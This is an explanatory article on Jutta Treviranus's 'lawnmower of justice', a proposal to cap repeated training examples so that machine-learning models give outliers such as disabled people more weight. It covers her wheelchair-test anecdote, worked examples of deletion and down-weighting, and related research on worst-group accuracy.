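# Jutta Treviranus's "lawnmower of justice": limiting repeated data so that AI learns from outliers

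## What Treviranus proposed and the problem it addresses

The "lawnmower of justice" is a proposal to remove most repeats of any common case from the data used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system, so that common cases no longer outweigh rare ones. Jutta Treviranus, who named the idea, directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre. She founded it at the University of Toronto in 1993, and it is now part of OCAD University, also in Toronto. She told Matt May in a podcast interview that her career began around 1980, just as the first personal computers appeared, when she had to work out how 12 students with disabilities could take part in post-secondary education.

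To build a machine-learning model, developers collect many examples, called training data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit them. The procedure is usually designed to minimize the average error over all the examples. Each example counts once in that average, so if 990 of 1,000 examples are alike, together they count 99 times as much as the other ten combined, and a model that gets all ten wrong can still be 99% accurate.

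Many measurements of people, such as height, come close to a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Its graph is the bell curve, which peaks at the average and slopes down to thin tails on both sides. About 68% of cases lie within one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of the average, and about 95% within two. An outlier is a case far out in the tails or, as a lecture in UBC's *Outlier Detection* (2021) defines it, an observation that differs from the rest by more than the usual noise. Some outliers are mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point. Others are correct records of unusual people, and Treviranus is concerned with these. *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019), which Treviranus co-authored, warns that routine data cleaning may mistake their data for measurement error and discard it.

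### The human starburst

Since 1979, Treviranus has asked almost everyone she meets what they need to thrive and take part fully in society. In a podcast interview, This is HCD's *Dr. Jutta Treviranus* (2026), she explained that the answers vary in so many ways that she can plot them only on a scatterplot with many dimensions. Whichever part of the data she took, the plot looked to her like a starburst. About 80% of the needs cluster in the central 20% of the space because they are similar. The remaining 20% scatter over the other 80% of the space, growing further apart towards a jagged outer edge, and the needs of people with disabilities tend to lie out there.

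In an essay for the Inclusive Design Research Centre, Treviranus equates this starburst with a normal distribution seen in three dimensions. She also connects it with the 80/20 rule, which goes back to Vilfredo Pareto's observation that a fifth of Italy's citizens owned four fifths of its land. She accepts the pattern but rejects the advice that the business writer Richard Koch later drew from it, which was to serve the easy middle and ignore the "difficult 20%".

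The figures of 80 and 20 are not very reliable. Treviranus herself calls her data set "fairly informal" and "ad hoc". The people whom a disability specialist happens to meet are not a random sample, and plotting open answers as points requires many decisions about what counts as similar, which she does not describe in these accounts. The proportions do fit a normal distribution in three dimensions, where 80% of the points lie within about 2.15 standard deviations of the centre. That ball fills a fifth of the space if the outer boundary is drawn at about 3.7 standard deviations, which leaves out fewer than one point in 200. With many dimensions the fit breaks down. Someone who is close to average in each of a hundred independent respects is still a little off in most of them, and these small differences add up, so hardly anybody ends up near the centre. The starburst is therefore better read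 as an illustration than as a measurement. Her argument needs only the premise that many people have much the same needs while some people, disabled people often among them, have needs that few others share.

In *We Count*, a talk for a workshop of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C, which sets technical standards for the web), Treviranus concludes that a system predicts very accurately for people in the middle, inaccurately for people further out, and wrongly for people at the edge. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference* (Treviranus, 2024) illustrates the same claim with a bullseye that has a label on each ring. In *The tyranny of the average*, published in University Affairs, she applies the claim to any statistical finding about a population, with or without AI.

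Treviranus's claim holds exactly when a system gives everybody the answer that suits the average person. Its error for each individual is that individual's distance from the average, which is by definition small in the middle and large at the edge. Few AI systems are that crude. A model that takes in details about a person can treat unlike people differently. How well it serves someone at the edge depends on whether the training data included anyone similar and whether that example carried enough weight to affect the result. Her claim therefore describes a tendency, which a model can avoid when those conditions are met.

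Treviranus argued in 2024 that AI would still favor the average even if its training data represented disabled people in full proportion to their numbers. This goes further than the common complaint that training data leave them out. Arithmetic partly supports her, because if 1% of people do something in an unusual way, a perfectly representative data set gives them 1% of the weight. Disabled people also can't combine their weight, because they differ from one another as much as from everyone else. In the podcast, she said that the only thing they have in common, as data, is their distance from the average.

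### The wheelchair test

Treviranus traces her alarm about AI to a test of models for automated vehicles. She says in the podcast that her Ministry of Transportation had asked for a trial of several systems that would decide whether a vehicle at an intersection should proceed, stop or turn. She tried them on a recording of a friend who gets around by pushing her wheelchair backwards. The friend is fast and good at it, but it looks so odd that people who see her in an intersection think she has lost control and try to push her back to the side she came from. Every model chose to proceed, so on a real road the vehicle would have run her over.

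The developers told Treviranus not to worry, because the models were immature and needed more data about people in wheelchairs in intersections. They added such data, in some cases oversampling it by giving it a larger share of the training set than it has in life. When she ran the test again, the models made the same choice with greater confidence. Her explanation is that the new examples showed wheelchairs moving forward, so the models predicted with more confidence that the wheelchair in her test would too.

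She dated the test to 2015 in the W3C talk and to 2013 in the 2026 podcast, where she also said that people often retell the story inaccurately. Trewin and colleagues report that a participant at an October 2018 workshop described a friend who propels a wheelchair backwards with their feet. This is very likely the same friend, but Trewin and colleagues do not mention a test.

The story is anecdotal evidence. She does not name the models in either telling, say how many there were, or give the confidence scores from before and after. The mechanism is still plausible, as a small calculation (not hers) shows. Suppose an observer has seen *n* people in wheelchairs, all moving forward, and wants to estimate the chance that the next one will move backwards. Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook estimate for such cases, gives 1/(*n* + 2). That is 1 in 22 (about 4.5%) after 20 people and 1 in 2,002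 (about 0.05%) after 2,000. A neural network does not compute this formula, but training on one-sided examples pushes its estimates in the same direction. The developers had added data about the right group without noticing that most people in that group move forward.

The calculation also shows a problem with Treviranus's proposal. If the training data contained nobody who moved backwards, the models failed for lack of such examples, and removing repeats would not have added any. Training on fewer forward-moving wheelchairs would have made the models less confident in their predictions, which might have been enough to make a cautious vehicle stop, but it would not have taught them how a person who pushes backwards moves.

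### Three sources of discrimination

In the W3C talk, Treviranus distinguishes three main sources of discrimination. The first is data gaps. Some people are missing from the data because nobody collected any about them or because they leave few digital traces, and proxy measures sometimes describe people badly. Data gaps also include data that analysts mistake for noise and delete to improve a system's performance. The second source is algorithmic bias, which arises when human prejudice affects how data are labelled and interpreted, or when the training data are already biased. The third, which she calls "much more fundamental", is the statistical method itself, because it favours whatever is common. In her April 2020 slides, *Making Artificial Intelligence Inclusive for Hiring and HR*, Treviranus headed this source "Statistics and the edges" and noted that disability often results in "n=1",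 a sample of one person.

Standard tests for bias have trouble detecting this last kind. They compare how a system treats a defined group with how it treats everyone else, and they need enough people in the group for a meaningful comparison. Trewin and colleagues give the example of an online test on an inaccessible website. The test does no harm to most wheelchair users, but people who rely on a keyboard or assistive software may be unable to finish it. An analyst who puts all of them into one "disabled" category can miss the problem, but splitting the category finely enough to reveal it may leave too few people in each group to compare.

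Treviranus proposed the lawnmower to address a problem with the statistical method. We Count, her centre's project on data and disability, describes the needs of disabled people as absent from the data, eliminated from it as outliers, or "overwhelmed by majority data". Removing repeated data can help with the last of these problems, but it cannot recover records that were deleted or never collected, and it does not correct prejudiced labels.

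Treviranus's proposal does have one advantage over the developers' remedy, because it requires no new data about anyone. Collecting more data on outliers puts their privacy at risk. Trewin and colleagues point out that if only one person in a neighbourhood uses a wheelchair, removing the name from the record hides very little. Verfassungsblog (2026) extends this concern to trained models, from which outsiders may be able to extract rare or unique information more easily than common information.

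### The proposal in her own words

Treviranus's descriptions of the lawnmower are only a few sentences long. The earliest one with a firm date appears in a message that John Foliot (2019), an accessibility strategist at Deque Systems, sent to a W3C mailing list on 10 July 2019. He was quoting an essay of hers that a colleague had just circulated, because he wanted to ask how short the lawnmower should cut. In it, she writes that she has "been playing with the Gaussian curve or normal distribution" to stop majority data from overwhelming the needs of people at the edge. Her method is to remove "all but a small number of repeats of any given data point". This "levels the hill", in her words, and she expects it to force the model to take outlying data into account as well.

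The "lawnmower of justice" keeps a few examples of each common case and discards the rest. This flattens the curve, which still reaches from one tail to the other, just as a mower shortens the grass without narrowing the lawn. Average people therefore stay in the data, although the image can suggest otherwise.

Foliot adds that Treviranus had presented the same ideas that year as keynote speaker at Web4All, a conference on web accessibility. She did not always include the lawnmower when she made the larger argument. Her slides for a 2019 keynote, *Deciding, measuring, & planning…*, cover the starburst and the 80/20 rule but don't mention the lawnmower. The phrase "lawnmower of justice" appears alone on a slide in the April 2020 hiring presentation, between a slide about cooperatively governed data trusts and one listing the advantages of AI that serves diversity, so she must have given any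 explanation aloud.

She says more in the W3C talk, which she gave during the COVID-19 pandemic. There she presents the lawnmower as one of several experiments to address the needs of people with disabilities, and calls it "a very early model". She states its purpose more pointedly than in the essay: "to take away the advantage you have by being similar to everyone else". She also describes the work as something "we" tried, where the essay uses "I". Presumably "we" means her centre, and a private exercise had become a shared project, though the pronoun is weak evidence of how much work went into it. She then lists benefits that "we found" in systems that value the edge, but gives no figures for them. She doesn't say in the essay passage or the talk what data she used or what kind of model she trained on them.

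The two descriptions also differ in what Treviranus removes, which is repeats of a data point in the essay and the top of a curve in the talk. For a single measurement that takes only a few values, such as shoe size, these are equivalent, because the height of the curve at each size is the number of people who wear it. They differ for recordings of people crossing a road. No two recordings are identical, so strictly there are no repeats to remove, and there is no curve to trim until somebody has decided which recordings are alike. Treviranus does not specify how to decide this or how many repeats may stay.

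## How to cap repeated data points

To try Treviranus's idea, a developer would have to choose the features (the properties that describe each case), decide how similar two cases must be to count as repeats, and set a cap *k* on how many repeats count. The developer would then delete the excess repeats or give them less weight, and train the model as usual. Treviranus specifies none of these choices in her known statements, so the formulas and numbers below are illustrations and may differ from what she did.

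The closest thing to a report of a trial is in *AI som inte diskriminerar* ("AI that does not discriminate"), a Swedish disability federation's announcement of a talk Treviranus was to give on 12 June 2019 (Funktionsrätt Sverige, 2019). According to the federation, she had tested filtering out the mass of similar data so that differences became more common, and results took longer to arrive, but the friend from the wheelchair test would not be run over. This brief secondhand account gives no method or figures. Treviranus's slides for the talk (2019), which have the same title, mention the lawnmower only by name, and she does not repeat the claim in her W3C talk. If the models did stop for her friend, lower confidence alone could explain it.

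A developer would also have to skip the routine data cleaning that deletes outliers as noise, because otherwise few outliers would remain for the cap to help.

### Deciding what counts as a repeat

This step is easy with shoe sizes, but it gets harder as the number of features grows. Suppose a survey asks 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and 90% of people give the same answer to each one. Two people agree on a single question with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and on all 100 with probability 0.82¹⁰⁰, which is about 1 in 400 million. A thousand people make only about half a million pairs, so the data almost certainly contains no exact repeats, even though everyone gives the common answer to most questions.

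For the same reason, as Verfassungsblog notes, a few linked characteristics can identify someone. Real features are often correlated, which makes exact repeats more common than in the survey example. Adding one precise measurement, such as walking speed in millimetres per second, makes them rare again.

The developer therefore needs a similarity measure, which says when two points are close enough to count as repeats. A common one is a weighted distance between two cases *x* and *y*:

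*d* = √(*a*₁(*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + *a*₂(*x*₂ − *y*₂)² + …)

Each term compares the two cases on one feature, and each *a* sets how much that feature matters. Two cases are repeats if *d* is at most some radius *r*.

These settings determine who is grouped with whom. In *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (2017), Treviranus describes a friend, called Adam in that piece, who propels his wheelchair backwards along a path that can seem erratic. A measure that gives enough weight to the direction he faces would keep him apart from other wheelchair users. A measure based on speed, position and the presence of a wheelchair might group him with hundreds of people rolling forwards, and the cap would then reduce his influence along with theirs.

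Capping data by existing categories, such as diagnoses, is easier, but these categories group unlike people. Treviranus told This is HCD that even blind people's needs vary greatly, depending partly on whether they were born blind. *What is the Point of Fairness?* (2019) also criticizes fairness methods for relying on well-defined traits. A cap based on distance doesn't require anyone to record who is disabled, but it does require features that capture the relevant differences.

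The radius *r* can be very hard to set. With 100 independent, equally weighted features, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, most pairs of people are about 14 units apart, and few are much closer or further. Raising *r* from 12 to 16 then increases the share of pairs that count as repeats from about 2% to about 97%. The jump is less sudden when features are correlated, but a small change in *r* can still turn a cap that does almost nothing into one that treats nearly everyone as the same.

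Near-repeats are also hard to separate into groups. If people within 2 cm of each other in height count as repeats, someone 170 cm tall matches someone 172 cm tall, who matches someone 174 cm tall, and a chain of matches could link the shortest person to the tallest. One solution is to divide the scale into fixed bands. Another is to skip grouping, count each point's neighbours within that distance, and give less weight to points with many neighbours.

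### A worked example

Once the data are in groups, a group of *n* points counts as *n* or *k*, whichever is smaller, written min(*n*, *k*). Suppose 1,000 records fall into groups of 700, 200, 80 and 15, plus 5 records that each resemble no other.

| Cap | Records that remain | Share of largest group | Share of group of 15 | Share of the 5 one-offs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 70% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
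| *k* = 100 | 300 | 33% | 5% | 1.7% |
| *k* = 20 | 80 | 25% | 19% | 6.25% |
| *k* = 1 | 9 | 11% | 11% | 56% |

A cap of 100 cuts the largest group's share by more than half but leaves the one-offs below 2%. The group with 80 members gains the most percentage points, rising from 8% to 27%. The cap has to be much lower to give the one-offs noticeable weight. A group no larger than the cap loses no data, so its share is divided by the fraction of the data that remains. With *k* = 20, 8% of the data remains, so the one-offs' share grows 12.5 times. Doubling the share of the rarest cases therefore always means discarding half the data, or half its total weight.

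With *k* = 1, five unusual people outweigh the other 995, and the model has nine records to learn from. In *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018), Shari Trewin warned that including outliers makes the learning task harder and leads to more complex models that may overfit, or fit accidental details of the training data that don't recur elsewhere. A model trained on nine records could memorize them all without learning any general pattern.

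The grouping affects the result as much as *k* does. Suppose a finer similarity measure splits the group of 700 into ten groups of 70. With *k* = 20, each of the ten keeps 20 records, so the old majority now has 200 of the remaining 260, or 77%, which is a larger share than it had before the cut. A coarser measure can also do harm. If it groups the five one-offs with the 700, the one-offs' expected share falls from 0.5% to about 0.2%.

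Charles Hall raised a similar problem in a W3C discussion about how to score the accessibility of websites. W3C's *Minutes of the Silver meeting of 12 July 2019* (2019) record his view that the bias came from how many criteria covered each kind of need, not from the points given for each criterion. A need split into many criteria collects more points in total, just as a majority split into many groups keeps more records.

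### Deletion and down-weighting

There are two ways to apply the cap. Deletion keeps *k* members of each large group, chosen at random, and throws the rest away. Treviranus's phrase about cutting off repeats suggests that she did this. Down-weighting keeps every record but gives each point in a group larger than *k* a weight of *k*/*n*, so that the group's weights add up to *k*. All other points have a weight of 1. The training procedure then minimizes a weighted average of the errors:

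(*w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

Here *e* is the model's error on a record and *w* is that record's weight. In the example with *k* = 20, each record has a weight of 1/35 in the group of 700, 1/10 in the group of 200, and 1/4 in the group of 80. The groups' shares are the same as under deletion. For any given model, the weighted average also equals the average error over many repetitions of the random deletion.

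Deleting the excess data points once, however, loses variety within the group. Suppose seven of the 700 people share an unusual trait that the similarity measure missed. If the developer keeps 20 of the 700 at random, there is an 82% chance that all seven are deleted. Down-weighting keeps them, although their combined share still falls from 0.7% to 0.25%. Neither method protects an outlier whom the measure has mistaken for a typical case, but down-weighting at least leaves the model an example to learn from.

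Down-weighting also loses less information than deletion. Statisticians estimate how many equally weighted records a weighted data set is equivalent to by dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. By this formula, with *k* = 20, the down-weighted data are equivalent to about 232 records, while deletion leaves 80.

Deletion still has two practical advantages. Training on 80 records takes less computation than training on 1,000, and the developer no longer has to store personal data about the other 920 people. A compromise is to keep all the records but draw a new random 20 from each large group on each pass through the data. Each pass is then as short as under deletion, and over many passes the training covers most of the variety.

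### Cutting a normal curve

For a single measurement, a cap is equivalent to a horizontal line across the normal curve. The lawnmower removes the part of the curve above the line.

Suppose the line is at the curve's height one standard deviation from the mean, which is 61% of the peak. This cut removes 20% of the data but raises the share of cases more than two standard deviations from the mean only from 4.6% to 5.7%, so a cut that looks severe on the graph hardly helps the people in the tails. If the line is at the curve's height two standard deviations from the mean, 14% of the peak, the cut removes 74% of the data and raises that share to 17%. At three standard deviations, it removes 97% and raises the share to 39%.

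The starburst gives a similar result. Its centre holds 80% of the needs in 20% of the space, so it is 16 times as dense as the periphery. Cutting the centre to the periphery's average density would remove 75% of all the data and raise the periphery's share from 20% to 80%. Treviranus's phrase "levels the hill" could mean this or something much milder.

### Foliot's question about the cutting height

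Foliot asked how long the grass should be, and why. He was writing mainly about how to score websites, for a W3C task force called Silver that was drafting new accessibility guidelines, but his points also apply to training data. The right height depends on what the grass is for. A suburban lawn does best at two to three inches, he wrote, while a putting green can be as short as an eighth of an inch but costs much more to maintain. Grass that is too short dies in a drought, and grass that is too long is less healthy and looks worse.

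He also complained that nobody had named a unit of measure. For training data, *k* is an unreliable unit because the same *k* can cut the curve at very different levels. If the heights of 1,000 men have a standard deviation of 7 cm and are sorted into 1 cm bands, *k* must be about 35 to cut the curve at its level one standard deviation from the mean. With 2 cm bands, *k* must be about 69, and with 10,000 men in 1 cm bands, about 346. The percentage of the data that remains is a better unit because it can be compared across data sets and shows directly how much the smallest groups gain.

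The right cap depends on the purpose, as Foliot said it would. A shoe manufacturer deciding how many pairs to make in each size should not cap repeated data at all, because it needs to know how common each size is. A low cap makes more sense for a vehicle at an intersection, since a needless stop wastes a few seconds and a failure to recognize an unusual pedestrian can kill someone. In an earlier message that day, Foliot had asked whether bias should be judged for all users together or for people with specific needs, and how specific those needs should be. Whoever chooses the similarity measure has to answer the same question.

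The only evidence about the lawnmower's cost is Funktionsrätt Sverige's remark that results took longer. This is a little surprising, because a smaller data set is quicker to go through. The extra time may have gone into sorting the data, or the model may have needed more rounds of training because the remaining cases had less in common. Treviranus maintains that planning for the edge costs less over time, but she was speaking of systems in general.

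Nobody on the mailing list answered the question about height. The next day another participant, Alastair Campbell, replied to Foliot's earlier message. Campbell (2019) had just drawn a normal curve for ordinary design work and flattened it for accessibility work, but he was unsure how the idea applied to guidelines. Foliot answered that any scoring system would need an algorithm and would not serve every user equally well. Campbell agreed and asked only that the calculation be explicit and understandable. W3C's list archive (2019) shows no further messages under that subject in July, and no answer from Treviranus is known.

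Léonie Watson wrote to the same list that day about the scoring system, without mentioning the lawnmower. Watson (2019) suggested multiplying a requirement's points by the number of user groups it helps rather than by the number of users. Every group then counts once, whatever its size, which amounts to a cap of one. She soon noticed that clear headings, which help three groups, would earn 30 points, while a way to turn off flashing content, which can cause seizures, would earn 10 because it helps only one group. She therefore added a second multiplier for how critical each need is. A cap on training data has the same limitation, because it accounts for how common a case is but not for how much harm a mistake about it would do.

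## How to judge whether the cap helps outliers

In the W3C talk, Treviranus says that "systems that value the edge" adapt to change, respond to the unexpected, detect risk, transfer to new contexts and last longer, and she expects them to reduce disparity. She is describing a whole class of systems and offers no comparison that would tie these benefits to the lawnmower, though a listener could mistake them for the experiment's results because she lists them right after discussing it. No published test or code for the lawnmower is known.

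The claim about longevity has other support. Treviranus told This is HCD that economic modelling and long-running evaluations of service design had shown that planning for the whole range of needs costs much less in the medium to long term. Services designed only for the middle need repeated patches as circumstances change. But this evidence is about services that offer people more choices, and the lawnmower only changes which examples a model learns from.

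### The wheelchair test with a cap

A cap cannot supply missing examples, so suppose the training data in Treviranus's test had contained one backward clip and 1,000 forward ones. A cap of *k* = 10 would keep only ten forward clips, raising the backward clip's share from 0.1% to 9%. If the cap down-weighted the forward clips instead of removing them, a mistake about the backward clip would count 100 times as much as a mistake about a forward one.

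But if the similarity measure ignores direction, all 1,001 clips fall into one group, and keeping ten at random deletes the backward clip 99% of the time. Down-weighting would keep the clip, but it would still have only 0.1% of the group's weight.

Developers could tell the vehicle how bad each kind of mistake is, but that may not remove the need for a cap, because the vehicle would still rely on its model's estimate of the chance of a collision. If hitting someone is 10,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, even a 0.1% chance of a collision is reason enough to stop. But a model that has learned that wheelchairs move forwards may put the chance far below 0.1% even while a wheelchair is coming backwards into the vehicle's path.

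The models may not have learned this. Whittaker, Alper and colleagues (2019), in *Disability, Bias, and AI*, quote a 2018 essay in which Treviranus writes that she "can only presume" it. They conclude that no amount of extra data can solve the problem. That is too strong, because the developers had added only the wrong kind of data, and clips of people moving backwards might well have helped. Their better argument is that disability is too varied and changeable for any set of categories to cover, which means that some ways of crossing a road will always be missing from the data.

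### Experiments on deletion and down-weighting

Researchers have tested methods similar to the cap, though not on data about disabled people. Deletion and down-weighting give each group the same share of the total weight, but Byrd and Lipton (2018) found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that the two methods can affect a neural network very differently. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights changed how many test pictures the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had disappeared. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed about a given test picture, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting values.

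This is probably because weights affect which training examples a model gets wrong, and a large enough network can get them all right. Xu, Ye and Ruan later explained the effect mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021). In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, deleting examples did change the predictions. Down-weighting examples also changed the predictions when they added regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. The regularization was a penalty on large internal values, and the size of the effect depended on the strength of the penalty as well as on the weights.

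*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) compared the two methods on models that had to decide whether celebrities in the CelebA photographs had blond hair. Few of the men did, and blond men made up less than 1% of the pictures, so a model could do well by treating every man as not blond. With down-weighting, the smallest model misclassified 25.6% of the group it did worst on. Large models misclassified more than 60%, even though they had classified every training picture correctly.

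Sagawa and colleagues then deleted pictures at random until all four combinations of sex and hair colour were as small as the group of blond men. This is a cap with *k* set to the size of the smallest group. It left only 3.4% of the data, yet a large model trained on what remained had a worst-group error of 15.1%. They attribute this to large models favouring solutions that require little memorization. When exceptions are rare, a model can use the shortcut for nearly everyone and memorize the exceptions, which doesn't help it classify new pictures of blond men. After the cut, exceptions are as common as typical cases, so using the shortcut no longer reduces how much the model has to memorize.

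*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves for a simple linear classifier that balancing groups by deleting data lowers error for the worst-performing group when the data have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. The jagged edge of Treviranus's starburst may resemble a heavy tail, but the bell curve in her description of the lawnmower has thin tails.

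Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared methods more broadly on four data sets of faces, birds, sentence pairs and online comments. They balanced either the classes, meaning the answers a model can give (such as blond or not blond), or finer groups within them (such as blond men). They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method on each data set. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over the four data sets. For the last column, they chose the settings by average accuracy, as a developer without group labels would have to.

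| Method | Settings chosen with group labels | Settings chosen without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Deletion, groups balanced | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Down-weighting, groups balanced | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Deletion, classes balanced | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Down-weighting, classes balanced | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Deleting examples by group beat ordinary training by about five points, but deleting them by class did worse than ordinary training. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that randomly deleting examples from a large class can remove nearly all of a small group within it.

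Deletion by group was also faster than ordinary training, with a median of 5 minutes per pass through the data compared with 39. But these data sets came with the groups already labelled, so nobody had to spend time finding repeats.

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) had the best average result. It deletes no data and keeps shifting weight towards whichever group currently has the highest error. Its advantage came mostly from the sentence pairs, where it reached 78.0%, compared with 68.9% for deletion and 67.6% for ordinary training. Balancing the groups of sentence pairs by deletion leaves only about 4% of the data, and Idrissi and colleagues think losing the rest cancelled most of the benefit of balancing.

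More recent work suggests that a milder cut may be enough. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) reports that a range of mixtures, including unbalanced ones, can serve small groups well, and that using training signals to set each group's share of the data was more efficient than making the groups equal. For the lawnmower, this would favour trying several values of *k* before cutting every group down to the size of the smallest.

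These results only partly apply to disability, because nearly all of them rely on labelled groups whose members share a trait. CelebA's training data, for example, has 1,387 blond men. If Treviranus is right that disabled people don't form a cluster, the smallest group may be a single person, and full balance would then mean *k* = 1.

*AIA²* (2026) describes two methods that don't use group labels during training. GEORGE sorts examples into clusters by how a network represents them internally. It is probably the closest to what the lawnmower requires, but it still looks for clusters. Just Train Twice trains a model briefly, then trains another with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong. This could pick out a lone outlier, but it averaged only 74.1% in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, barely above ordinary training. Even in the 2026 experiments, its settings were chosen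 using a small set of examples with group labels.

### What a single rare example can do

The experiment closest to Treviranus's "n=1" measures the effect of individual training examples, so it needs no groups. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained thousands of networks on random subsets of standard image collections. They compared networks that had seen a given picture with networks that hadn't, and estimated how much that picture helped the networks classify each test picture. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, they found 888 test pictures that depended heavily on particular memorized training pictures. For 774 of these, only one training picture had a large effect.

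They then removed the influential training pictures and trained again. Overall accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 73.5%, but accuracy on the 888 test pictures fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. This is good evidence for Treviranus's complaint about data cleaning, since it shows that deleting a few odd records can seriously harm similar cases while hardly changing the average. Some of the effect came from near-duplicate photographs, but most of the pairs were weaker matches, which looked alike but didn't come from the same set of photographs.

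The same result counts against her view that the average will outweigh data about outliers even when those data are present, because these rare pictures had their effect without any cap. The blond men in CelebA fared much worse, although the large networks had memorized them too. Memorizing an example seems to help a network with close look-alikes, but it doesn't stop the network from using a shortcut that works for almost everyone else. If so, a cap should be most useful where common cases support a rule that usually holds but sometimes fails, such as "wheelchairs move forwards", and where the data include enough exceptions to learn from.

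### Errors, lost accuracy and privacy

A cap gives more weight to anything rare, including mistakes. In the earlier example of 1,000 records, suppose two of the five one-offs are recording errors. With *k* = 20, the errors' share rises from 0.2% to 2.5%. An automatic filter may not remove them reliably, because the pictures that networks memorized most in Feldman and Zhang's study were a mixture of unusual and mislabelled ones. Feldman had earlier concluded from theoretical work that useful rare examples can be statistically indistinguishable from useless ones. People can check the one-offs instead. Checking five takes little time, and Trewin and colleagues recommend consulting people who are themselves outliers while preparing the data. But a million records with the same proportions would include 5,000 one-offs to check.

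The cap may also make a model worse for the majority. If backward movement really occurs once in 1,001 cases, a model trained as though it occurred once in 11 will raise too many false alarms. If the model outputs a well-calibrated probability, a developer can correct this by dividing the predicted odds by 100, but that also removes the extra caution the cap provided.

Measured losses in average accuracy have sometimes been small. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports nearly identical average accuracy on the bird and celebrity data however the classes were balanced, while worst-group accuracy changed greatly. But balancing the classes by deletion keeps about 46% of the bird data and 30% of the celebrity data, far more than balancing the groups does. Sagawa and colleagues report an average error of 11.1% for their large model after deletion and 11.3% for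 their small model after down-weighting. Since both methods favour rare groups, this comparison doesn't show how much average accuracy either loses compared with ordinary training. They say that average accuracy benefits from large models and from using all the data.

Discarding data at random lowers accuracy. Feldman and Zhang's networks reached 75.9% on CIFAR-100 with all the training pictures and 72.3% with a random 70% of them. The lawnmower may do less harm because it deletes only where there are many similar examples, and those are the easiest to do without. Feldman and Zhang suggest that most randomly chosen pictures are easy and add nothing to accuracy. Whether this is true of the examples the lawnmower deletes depends on how well its similarity measure identifies true repeats.

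Privacy is the hardest of these problems, because a cap increases the influence of records from unique people, who are already easy to re-identify, while removing repeated data from more typical people. The usual technical protection limits how much a model can memorize. But Feldman and Zhang warn that such limits disproportionately harm under-represented groups, so they could undo the accuracy gains the cap was meant to provide. Trewin and colleagues propose giving people control over who may use their data, for what purpose and for how long. That would make consent more meaningful, but it would not stop a trained model from revealing what it had memorized.

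### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would train the same kind of model on several versions of one data set: the full data, data capped by deletion and by down-weighting at several values of *k*, and data cut at random to the same size as the capped data. Feldman and Zhang also used random deletion as a control. It helps show whether a benefit comes from removing repeats or from training on less data, which can make a model less confident in all its predictions. Each version would need several runs, because results vary with the random choices made in deletion and training.

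Treviranus claims that predictions get worse with distance from the average, so the most direct test is to compare the error at each distance with and without the cap. If the cap works, the error should fall for the people furthest from the average. Because hardly anybody is near the average when there are many features, the testers should also sort people by how many close neighbours they had in the original data. They will need to recruit outliers deliberately, because with only 100 people in the outermost band, an error rate of 20% would be uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way.

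Testers should also report worst-group accuracy, but it can miss someone who belongs to no defined group. Trewin and colleagues propose choosing a set of outliers at the start of a project and working out test cases and expected outcomes with them. If each person supplies several recordings, the testers can calculate an error rate per person and report the average for the 5% of people with the highest rates. The developers should have a separate set of outliers for choosing *k* and the other settings. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, choosing settings by average accuracy lowered the worst-group accuracy of deletion by group by about ten points.

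To test the claims about the unexpected and new contexts, the developers would have to hold back whole kinds of cases from training. They could train the models without any examples of wheelchairs moving backward and then test them on some, or train them in one city and test them in another. Whittaker and colleagues describe a real failure of this kind, in which an automated Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Investigators found that the system did not recognize pedestrians outside crosswalks. It detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, classified her as a vehicle and then kept changing its classification. A test that used only people at crosswalks would have missed the problem.

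The testers must also count needless stops for ordinary pedestrians, or a car that never moved would get a perfect score. To measure longevity, they could retest the same trained models, unchanged, on data collected a few years later.

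## How the idea was received and what Treviranus has proposed since

The lawnmower idea came up in the W3C's Silver task force during an exchange about bias. On 10 July 2019 Jeanne Spellman sent the people working on the scoring system a talk by Cathy O'Neil about harmful algorithms. Judy Brewer, who directed the W3C's Web Accessibility Initiative, replied with a talk by Joy Buolamwini and Treviranus's essay "Sidewalk Toronto and Why Smarter Is Not Better". Brewer called the research interesting but did not mention the lawnmower. Later that day Foliot said it was the idea that had struck him most. Spellman had already pointed out that the group collected no big data and used no sophisticated AI, which may be why nobody took up his question about the cutting height.

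Whittaker and colleagues cite the same essay and date it to 30 October 2018, so the lawnmower is at least eight months older than Foliot's message, unless Treviranus added the passage later. The report by Whittaker and colleagues discusses the essay but leaves out the remedy Treviranus proposed in it. They thank her for "generous edits and suggestions" to the report.

### Uptake in research

In searches of the web and research preprints, only Treviranus and Foliot, who was quoting her, use the phrase "lawnmower of justice." Its rarity is weak evidence about the idea's merit, since she gave researchers no method to test and no result to cite. Anyone who cuts down common data and calls it by its ordinary name, undersampling, has no reason to use her phrase. Searches can also miss lectures and unpublished work.

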